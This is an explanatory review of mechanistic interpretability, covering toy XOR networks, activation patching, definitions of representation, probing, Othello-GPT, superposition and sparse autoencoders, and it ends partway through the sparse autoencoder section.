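# Finding Human Concepts and Algorithms in Trained Neural Networks

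## Trained networks and what interpretability looks for

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set automatically during training. A large network has billions of weights, and its developers can inspect every one and still not know how the network gets from the pixels of a photograph to the label "dog".

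Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field of mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Nanda (2024), in a conference talk titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the work to taking a compiled program, the raw instructions that a computer runs, and recovering source code that a programmer could read. The comparison works only if there is something like source code to recover. Nanda called this the field's core hypothesis and acknowledged that it is controversial in some circles.

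### A network small enough to read

Networks consist of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The list of activations in a layer is that layer's activation vector, which is the input to the next layer.

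Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. A single neuron cannot compute it, but lecture slides from the University of Illinois show that two neurons in a middle layer are enough. Write u for a rule that gives 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle neurons are then

h₁ = u(0.5 − x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = u(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

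The neuron h₁ fires only when neither input is on, and h₂ only when both are. The output neuron, u(0.5 − h₁ − h₂), fires when neither h₁ nor h₂ does, so it correctly fires when exactly one input is on. Call this network A. The slides present it as one of many solutions. Another is network B, in which h₁ = u(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) fires when only the first input is on, h₂ = u(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) fires when only the second is, and the output neuron, u(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5), fires when either h₁ or h₂ does.

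| Inputs | Activation vector in A ("neither", "both") | Activation vector in B ("only first", "only second") | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Nobody who saw only the outputs could tell A from B.

The table also shows why researchers look beyond single neurons. No middle neuron in A tracks whether the two inputs are equal, but the sum h₁ + h₂ does, since it is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. Taking that sum amounts to measuring how far the activation vector lies along a diagonal line, or direction, in the two-dimensional space of possible vectors. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a candidate unit of meaning, whether it is a single neuron or a direction that combines several.

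Practical networks have thousands of neurons per layer and mostly use gentler rules than u. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Training, and the role of chance

A person chose the weights of A and B, but nobody could do that for a network that labels photographs. Training instead starts with random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

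Ordinary training scores a network only on its final output, so two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps get the same score. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In Nanda's example, a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, turned out to use trigonometry, although it was scored only on right answers.

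The trained network also depends on chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all with the same code and source text. The seeds changed the starting weights and the way the text was shuffled into batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely varied between runs, apart from two outlying runs at the largest size. But the runs differed considerably in their individual answers, with agreement settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

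*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that each model gives to every possible next token. The models became more similar early in training, then diverged. Only the larger models converged again, and they did so slowly. Agreement was also more reliable on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. These comparisons from both studies cover only outputs, so they don't show how much the networks have in common internally. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about anything found in a single trained network, since a different seed might not have produced it.

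### The transformer

Most of the networks in the later sections are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. Interpretability researchers now tend to describe transformers the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

A transformer splits its text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. It then carries one running vector per token, called the residual stream, through all its layers. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by some of its weights, and "writes" to it by adding its own result. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The network converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

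The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's vector separately. Like the XOR networks above, an MLP layer has a row of neurons in the middle, and these are usually what people mean by neurons in a language model.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjust the weights around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 17th number in the stream, to mean anything. There is more reason to expect this of an MLP neuron, because the network applies a non-linear rule such as ReLU to each neuron's sum separately, and a rotation would change the result. Bereska and Gavves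 (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add that features can line up with neurons in such a layer but need not.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. This is one reason researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have neurons, and one reason they use sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

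### Ablation and interchange intervention

Watching activations can suggest what a part of a network does. To test the suggestion, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or fixing it at its average over many inputs. If the output gets worse, the network was relying on that part. In network A, zeroing the "neither" neuron makes the answer for the input 0, 0 wrong but does not change the other three answers.

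An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the output shifts towards the other input's answer, the part carries information that distinguishes the two inputs. For example, the "neither" neuron in A has the value 1 on the input 0, 0. If we put that value in while running A on 0, 1, the output flips from 1 to 0.

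Usage varies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, while some authors count ablations as patches as well.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the choice between the two techniques matters. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a location, and an ablation may do damage by destroying any of this information. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeroing also typically puts a network into a state unlike any that occurred in training. Interchange interventions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. For example, copying the "neither" value from a run of network A on 0, 0 into a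 run on 1, 1 leaves the "neither" and "both" neurons on together, which no real input can do.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) gave a recording of rain to a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. When they replaced the output of the first MLP layer with the output saved from a vacuum cleaner recording, the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network changed its answer. The same swap in the second or third MLP layer also changed the answer. This is good evidence that the early layers carry information that distinguishes the two recordings, but much weaker evidence that they hold a concept of a vacuum cleaner, because the two sounds differ in many ways and the swap transfers any of those differences that the layer carries.

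Ablation can make an important part look minor because other parts may compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that do little until a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job, and then make up for part of the lost effect, about 70 per cent in one set of measurements. Copying a part's activity from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that part is enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary. These tests can give different results when either of two parts can do the job alone, because each is then sufficient but not necessary.

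### The claims of "Zoom In"

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in March 2020. They had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, and they made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. They modelled these claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

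The researchers claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Both the images they generated to excite such a neuron and the photographs that excited it most were full of curves. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding as its neighbour in the family started to respond. They also used their understanding of how the neurons worked to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. But they also reported a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they could find nothing these have in common. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic.

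The claim about circuits was that weights connect features into circuits that people can also understand. A curve detector, for instance, receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at similar angles, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those at opposing angles. Further into the network, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, then join in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

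The universality claim was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks of different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought that research on circuits could survive if universality proved false, though it might then have to concentrate on a few especially important networks. Five years later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still described universality as an unproven hypothesis.

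### Questions that the claims run together

These claims bundle several questions whose answers can differ.

One question is whether a given concept is in the network at all. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Some researchers break the network into parts and ask what each part does, while others start from a concept and search for parts that match it. With either approach, they may mistake a correlate for the concept itself. For example, a neuron that fires on every dog in a collection of photographs might be responding to fur. Olah and colleagues complained that the field lacked clear language for distinguishing a concept from its correlates.

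A concept may be present in a layer's activations without affecting anything the network computes later. Even when it does have an effect, showing that the network carries out a proposed algorithm also requires showing that the network combines its features in the steps the algorithm specifies.

An explanation of a network also may not be unique. One can describe network A as checking for "neither" and for "both" and outputting 1 if both checks fail, or as using the diagonal direction to test whether the inputs are equal and then reversing the result. Both descriptions fit all four inputs. If a network with six weights and three constants can be explained in two ways, a successful explanation of a large network may well have competing explanations that nobody has tried.

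Whether other networks share a concept depends on what one compares. Networks A and B have no middle neuron in common, but the diagonal direction tracks "equal" in A and "different" in B, which is the same information with the sign reversed. Comparing directions would therefore find a match that comparing neurons misses. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, argues that the question "are circuits universal?" combines several separate questions. The two models it compares had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over the layers. Two models are too few to isolate the cause of these differences.

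Finally, people may or may not share the concept. Image networks rely on texture more than people do, and Sharkey and colleagues cite networks that recognise elephants by their hide and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Bereska and Gavves warn that networks could converge on features that match no human concept, in which case agreement between networks would be little evidence of agreement with people. People can also understand some features without having had the concept beforehand. Olah and colleagues had not expected detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, but found them simple after working out what they detected.

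The sections that follow take these questions in this order, beginning with what it takes for a network to represent a concept.

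## What it takes for a network to represent a concept

Machine learning researchers often call any internal activity of a network a "representation". Philosophers usually also expect a representation to help explain what the network does. If a language model represents whether a noun is singular or plural, for example, this should help explain why it picks "is" over "are".

### Two definitions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from what concepts do for people. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell which transport systems are metros, and a child who has learned addition can solve sums that she has never seen. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

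- **Coactivation:** the part is active on instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it used to get right.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines representation relative to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. The activation vectors that a layer produces over those inputs represent a property if they meet three criteria:

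- **Information:** the vectors carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Harding's notion of use closely resembles Freiesleben's functional role. Information is a little weaker than coactivation, since a neuron that turns off whenever a dog appears carries information about dogs even though it isn't active for them. The larger difference is that Freiesleben's account has no counterpart to misrepresentation.

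### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation differs from saying that BERT has no information about parts of speech. To test the explanation, the researcher would change the activation vector so that it indicates a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BERT rates the sentence as more grammatical.

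The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives an older philosophical reason, which it traces to Franz Brentano 150 years ago. If representing something includes the possibility of getting it wrong, then statistical information is not enough, because it is only correlation and a correlation cannot be mistaken. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire, but it is not mistaken when there is no fire.

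In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman objects to the misrepresentation requirement because accuracy and success don't always go together. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways serves a driver who stays on them, while a perfect map will reliably mislead a driver who holds it the wrong way round. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false.

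The maps show that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. But Harding claims only that it is one source of failure, and the bad map of Toronto is itself a wrong representation. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over whether a researcher must show that something can misrepresent before calling it a representation. This requirement matters most when two properties nearly always occur together, because a researcher can tell which one the network represents only from inputs that have one without the other.

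### What a probe shows

Researchers usually test for information with a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model carries a noun's number (singular or plural). She runs the model on several thousand sentences and saves the activation vector h at each noun with the correct label. She sets some of these pairs aside and uses the rest to fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activation vectors. She then measures how often the sign is right on the pairs she set aside and compares this with a baseline, such as always guessing the more common label.

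Harding makes the link to information exact. The information that h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The probe's expected loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability, cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits proves that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits about number. A failed probe proves much less, because a different probe might have succeeded.

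A successful probe can also mislead, because a powerful enough one may just memorise which words are plural. Hewitt and Liang proposed "control tasks" in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can do well only by memorising them. If a probe scored 97 per cent on the real labels and 95 per cent on the random ones, its high real score would be little evidence about the network. The notes *Probes and Validity* call the gap between the two scores selectivity. A large gap makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still be reading a correlate of the property, or something that the network never uses.

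### Testing use: TCAV, erasure and steering

Kim and colleagues' method of testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) relates what a probe finds to the network's predictions. As Freiesleben describes it, the researcher collects images that show a concept and images that do not, runs both sets through a trained classifier, and fits a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the probe's boundary. The researcher then tests whether moving activations along this vector would change the predictions. Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

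In TCAV, the example images alone define the concept. If basketballs are the only orange objects in those images, the "basketball" vector may be a vector for orange. TCAV also cannot test for a concept that nobody can supply examples of, so it cannot find predictive features that people do not use.

Erasure tests whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it. One method, iterative null-space projection, fits a linear probe, removes from every activation vector the part the probe relies on, fits a new probe to the remainder, and repeats this until linear probes fail. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using the information. Harding adds that it must do worse in the expected way. If information about the subject's grammatical number is erased, a model completing "the man with the children" should no longer reliably choose "is" over "are". A switch to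 "was" and "were" would suggest that the erasure had damaged something else.

Network A, the XOR network described earlier, is small enough to check by hand. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they are not. Erasing the diagonal direction that carries this sum turns the activation vector (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5), and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. The sum is now 0 for every input, so the network always outputs 1, which is wrong whenever the inputs are equal. The network therefore used the information, but erasing the direction did not destroy it. No linear probe can now separate equal from unequal inputs, because the activation for unequal inputs lies midway between the two activations for equal inputs. A non-linear probe still could, by checking whether h₁ and h₂ differ. Harding notes that the inventors of null-space projection also found in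 practice that a non-linear probe could recover the property after erasure.

Erasure can also remove too much, because properties may share directions. Harding therefore asks researchers to train probes for other properties and check that erasure barely changes those probes' predictions. They cannot test every property, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on which ones they choose.

Steering adds a concept vector to a network's activations while it runs. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to obtain the vector. Some methods calculate it from the network's activations on inputs related to the concept, while others search for the vector that best produces outputs that fit the concept. If the vector was found by searching, a change in the output is not evidence that the network already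 represented the concept, because the researchers chose the vector for that effect. Even if the vector was calculated from activations, steering shows that adding it is enough to change behaviour, but not that the network relies on that direction without steering. Adding a large vector can also produce activations that no real input would.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the most thoroughly studied example, a small transformer called Othello-GPT that was trained on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs that they trap between their own. The training games consisted of random legal moves, and the network saw them only as lists of squares, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. After training, its top prediction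 for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that begin at the square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict from the activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the trained network's best layer.

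Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the worry that a powerful probe might produce such results by recovering the list of moves from the activations, learning the rules and computing the board itself. Comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this worry. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, but non-linear probes trained on them still got more than 25 per cent of the squares wrong. Training must therefore have brought the information much closer to a description of the board.

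Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear form by changing the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at four depths in the same network.

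| Probe | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Exclusive or (XOR) explains the pattern. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white in the other two cases. To get from "mine" or "yours" to a colour, a probe must compute the XOR of that label and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do that, for the same reason that a single neuron cannot, but a probe with a middle row of neurons can. The network already contained the information, and the non-linear probe added the XOR step itself.

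Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their probe decoded a board with one square changed. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for that square at every layer. They tried 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. When the alteration changed a disc's colour, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position with no intervention, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method and 0.10 with Nanda and colleagues' method. When the alteration emptied a square, the averages were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, a result that a stored list of games could not explain.

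This is strong evidence for information and use. It also meets Harding's misrepresentation criterion, at least in principle, because after an edit the network's activations encode a board that differs from the one in the actual game, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on the encoded board. Explaining one of the network's own rare mistakes would require another experiment, in which researchers correct the encoded board and check whether the network stops predicting the illegal move.

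However, the board explains only part of how the network finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the midpoint of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board still worked in end games, leaving only 0.112 errors per position, so a network can evidently use a representation without depending on it for every answer.

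Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report recovering the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This makes it unlikely that representing the board is a quirk of one network. The accuracy is evidence that the models contain information about the board, but it doesn't show whether they use that information.

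### Unit tests for concepts

Concepts also combine with one another. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into four tests of this, modelled on unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. Lovering and Pavlick generated images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on other images, and used linear classifiers to name the class and to detect its component concepts.

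The networks largely passed three tests:

- **Grounding.** The system should name images by the features that define the classes. It was right about 98 per cent of the time. When 99 per cent of each class shared a colour in training and the test images broke that link, the networks with earlier training still scored 75 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for guessing.
- **Types.** A detector for "vertical" should work whatever the shape. Detectors that had seen each concept in only one class were right about 75 per cent of the time on unfamiliar combinations, and those that had seen more classes did better.
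- **Modularity.** Erasing the layout should leave the shape and outline readable. It mostly did, though with less varied training examples the erasure sometimes damaged the other concepts too.

All five networks failed the causal test. After the researchers erased the layout, the classifier that named the classes should have done no better than chance at distinguishing classes that differed only in layout, but it did far better. Erasing more directions made it worse at everything, including the concepts the researchers wanted to preserve.

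One explanation Lovering and Pavlick consider is that the networks represent "horizontal ovals" as a separate concept, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier relies on the combination. They also looked for signs that the networks build the combinations from the components over successive layers. The components did become readable before the combinations, but the mistakes on individual images did not match. When the detector confused ovals with rectangles in an image, the classifier often did not confuse the corresponding classes.

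The failure is weak evidence that the concepts play no causal role. Lovering and Pavlick removed only one direction per concept in the main test, and a linear classifier could still tell the layouts apart, so the erasure must have left linear information about layout behind. Harding's standard for a proper test of use requires reducing the information for every plausible way of decoding it, and this test did not meet it. Lovering and Pavlick say they cannot tell whether the problem lay in the representation or the erasure.

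### Hard cases for the definitions

Network A contains a property that a probe can decode but the network does not use. The number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2) equals 1 − h₁ + h₂, so a linear probe would read the count perfectly. But the output neuron depends only on h₁ + h₂, which is the same whether the count is 0 or 2, so the network uses only whether the count is 1. Erasing the direction from which the probe reads the count changes none of the four answers. Under both definitions, the network does not represent the count, which is sensible, although a researcher who relied on probes alone would say that it does. This is much harder to establish in a large network, because the later layers might decode the same information in a way that nobody has tested.

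Correlated properties are more troublesome. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A neuron in a similar classifier might respond to snow. If every husky in a set of photographs stood in snow and no wolf did, the neuron would be active on every husky, and removing it would ruin the classifier's ability to recognise them. On these photographs, the neuron would meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing "husky", as well as Harding's criteria of information and use.

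A photograph of a husky on grass separates huskies from snow. The neuron stays inactive, which could be either a mistake about huskies or a correct indication that there is no snow, so the possibility of error does not by itself settle which property the neuron represents. Activating the neuron would probably correct the network's answer to "husky", as one would expect if the neuron had misrepresented the dog. But activating it also makes a probe for snow detect snow, which violates Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties alone. To discover this, a researcher has to think of snow and find photographs in which it does not coincide with huskies. Harding accepts that when nobody can separate two properties, it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the network represents. This is also a reason to prefer Yetman's version on one point. Yetman ties representation to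 behaviour across all the situations to which a feature is relevant, so success on one convenient collection of photographs would not be enough.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, raises a different concern, that a network might use the right property and still lack the concept. On Boge's account, concepts belong to a system in which they can combine. A dog can apply different concepts to another dog, treating it sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and can apply the same concept to different animals. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it with others, as biology students do when they learn what else is relevant to genetics. A network trained on a single objective may never learn such connections. It might label dogs correctly without linking "dog" to "leg", "fur" and "ears", and so fail at a new task that depends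 on those links.

Boge says that such a network has a functional concept proxy. A proxy plays all the causal roles that a concept would play in a given set of tasks, but does not play all of them in at least one task outside that set. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers built it that way, whereas neural networks can develop proxies of their own.

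A proxy can pass every test in this section, including Freiesleben's conditions and Harding's criteria, if it is tested only on tasks where it works. Testing it on new tasks might distinguish it from a concept, but failure there would not be decisive. Freiesleben points out that people learn concepts by degrees, and that a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Like a proxy, what the child has functions as the concept of addition in some tasks but not in others. To show that a network has a mere proxy, one has to show that its version lacks the connections to other concepts, not just that it has limits.

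It is an open question whether networks represent inferential relations between concepts. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial relations of this kind, but judges that researchers' ability to identify the concepts is severely limited. Lovering and Pavlick's results are similarly mixed on a small scale. Their detectors found the same "vertical" in combinations that were not in the detectors' training data, but Lovering and Pavlick failed to show that the combinations depend on it.

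## Which units carry concepts: neurons, directions or learned dictionaries

Every test in the previous section starts with a part of the network that a researcher has already picked out. The main candidates for parts that carry concepts are neurons, directions and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Neurons are the simplest, because they are already in the network's design and nobody has to search for them. Directions are more general, since a concept may involve several neurons at once, as "equal" involves both middle neurons of network A. But a space has infinitely many directions, and a probe finds one only for a concept that the researcher already had in mind and could label. An SAE learns a dictionary of latents without labels, each with its own direction, so the dictionary may contain concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, the SAE is a second trained network and makes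 errors of its own.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

Chris Olah, whose team had defined the hypothesis this way, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflates two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so a single number captures everything about a feature on a given input. The second is that features add linearly. When several features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer without changing direction. Olah considers the second claim much more fundamental. In his view, most interpretability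 methods would need little change if some features had more than one dimension, but if features did not add linearly, researchers would have to reconsider even how they think about a network's weights.

Most of the evidence concerns whether features combine by addition. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and steering adds a vector to them. When either method works, it suggests that addition describes features well, but it doesn't show that a feature has only one dimension.

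Days of the week are the standard example of a feature with more than one dimension. If a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre shows how strongly that day is present. This feature needs two dimensions, but it can add to other features as a one-dimensional feature does. The directions for Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62, so a read-out for Monday also responds to Tuesday. This overlap would be unwanted between unrelated features, but between neighbouring days it reflects a real relation.

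One could also describe the circle as seven one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. Olah suggests that continuity would favour the two-dimensional description. If the network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle contains more than seven separate days. A probe for a single day works under either description, because each day has a direction in both.

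### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks also contain polysemantic neurons, such as the one in *Zoom In* that responds to both cats and cars. Superposition is the best-known explanation for these neurons.

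A small example shows how it works. Suppose an activation vector has only two coordinates, and the network needs to keep track of three features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so the network spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer reads feature i by computing wᵢ·h. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is on lowers the read-outs of the other two by 0.5, an effect called interference.

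| Features on | Activation vector h | Read-out 1 | Read-out 2 | Read-out 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, ReLU turns the two negative read-outs into zeros, and the output matches the input exactly. When two are on, each has a read-out of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are on, their vectors cancel, and the output is the same as when all three are off.

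How much superposition helps depends on how rare the features are. If each of the three features is on independently with probability p, at least two are on together with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, superposition therefore goes wrong on about 0.03 per cent of inputs. If the network instead gave two features perpendicular directions and dropped the third, it would be wrong whenever the third was on, which is 1 per cent of inputs. For p = 0.5, both arrangements go wrong on half of all inputs, so superposition has no advantage by this count. The hypothesis therefore applies to sparse features, meaning ones that are usually off.

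Interference is also much weaker in larger spaces. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.03. The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the two coordinates in the example were neurons, the first would have the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it would look polysemantic. Some neurons must respond to several features whenever a layer represents more features than it has neurons. But a neuron can also look polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that helps compute the first square fires when x is large and also when y is large. These may look like two unrelated triggers,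 although the network has only two quantities to track. A neuron may also have a single trigger that the observer does not recognise. To someone who has never studied thermodynamics, a neuron that tracks entropy would seem to respond to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer has more meaningful directions than neurons, and nobody knows in advance what they are. Researchers train SAEs to find them. An SAE takes an activation vector h with d entries and has a dictionary of m latents, where m is usually several times d. It computes

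f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre.

The first line, the encoder, gives a list f of m numbers, one for how strongly each latent fires. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from that list. Column j of W_dec is the direction that latent j adds. The b terms are constants that the SAE also learns. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

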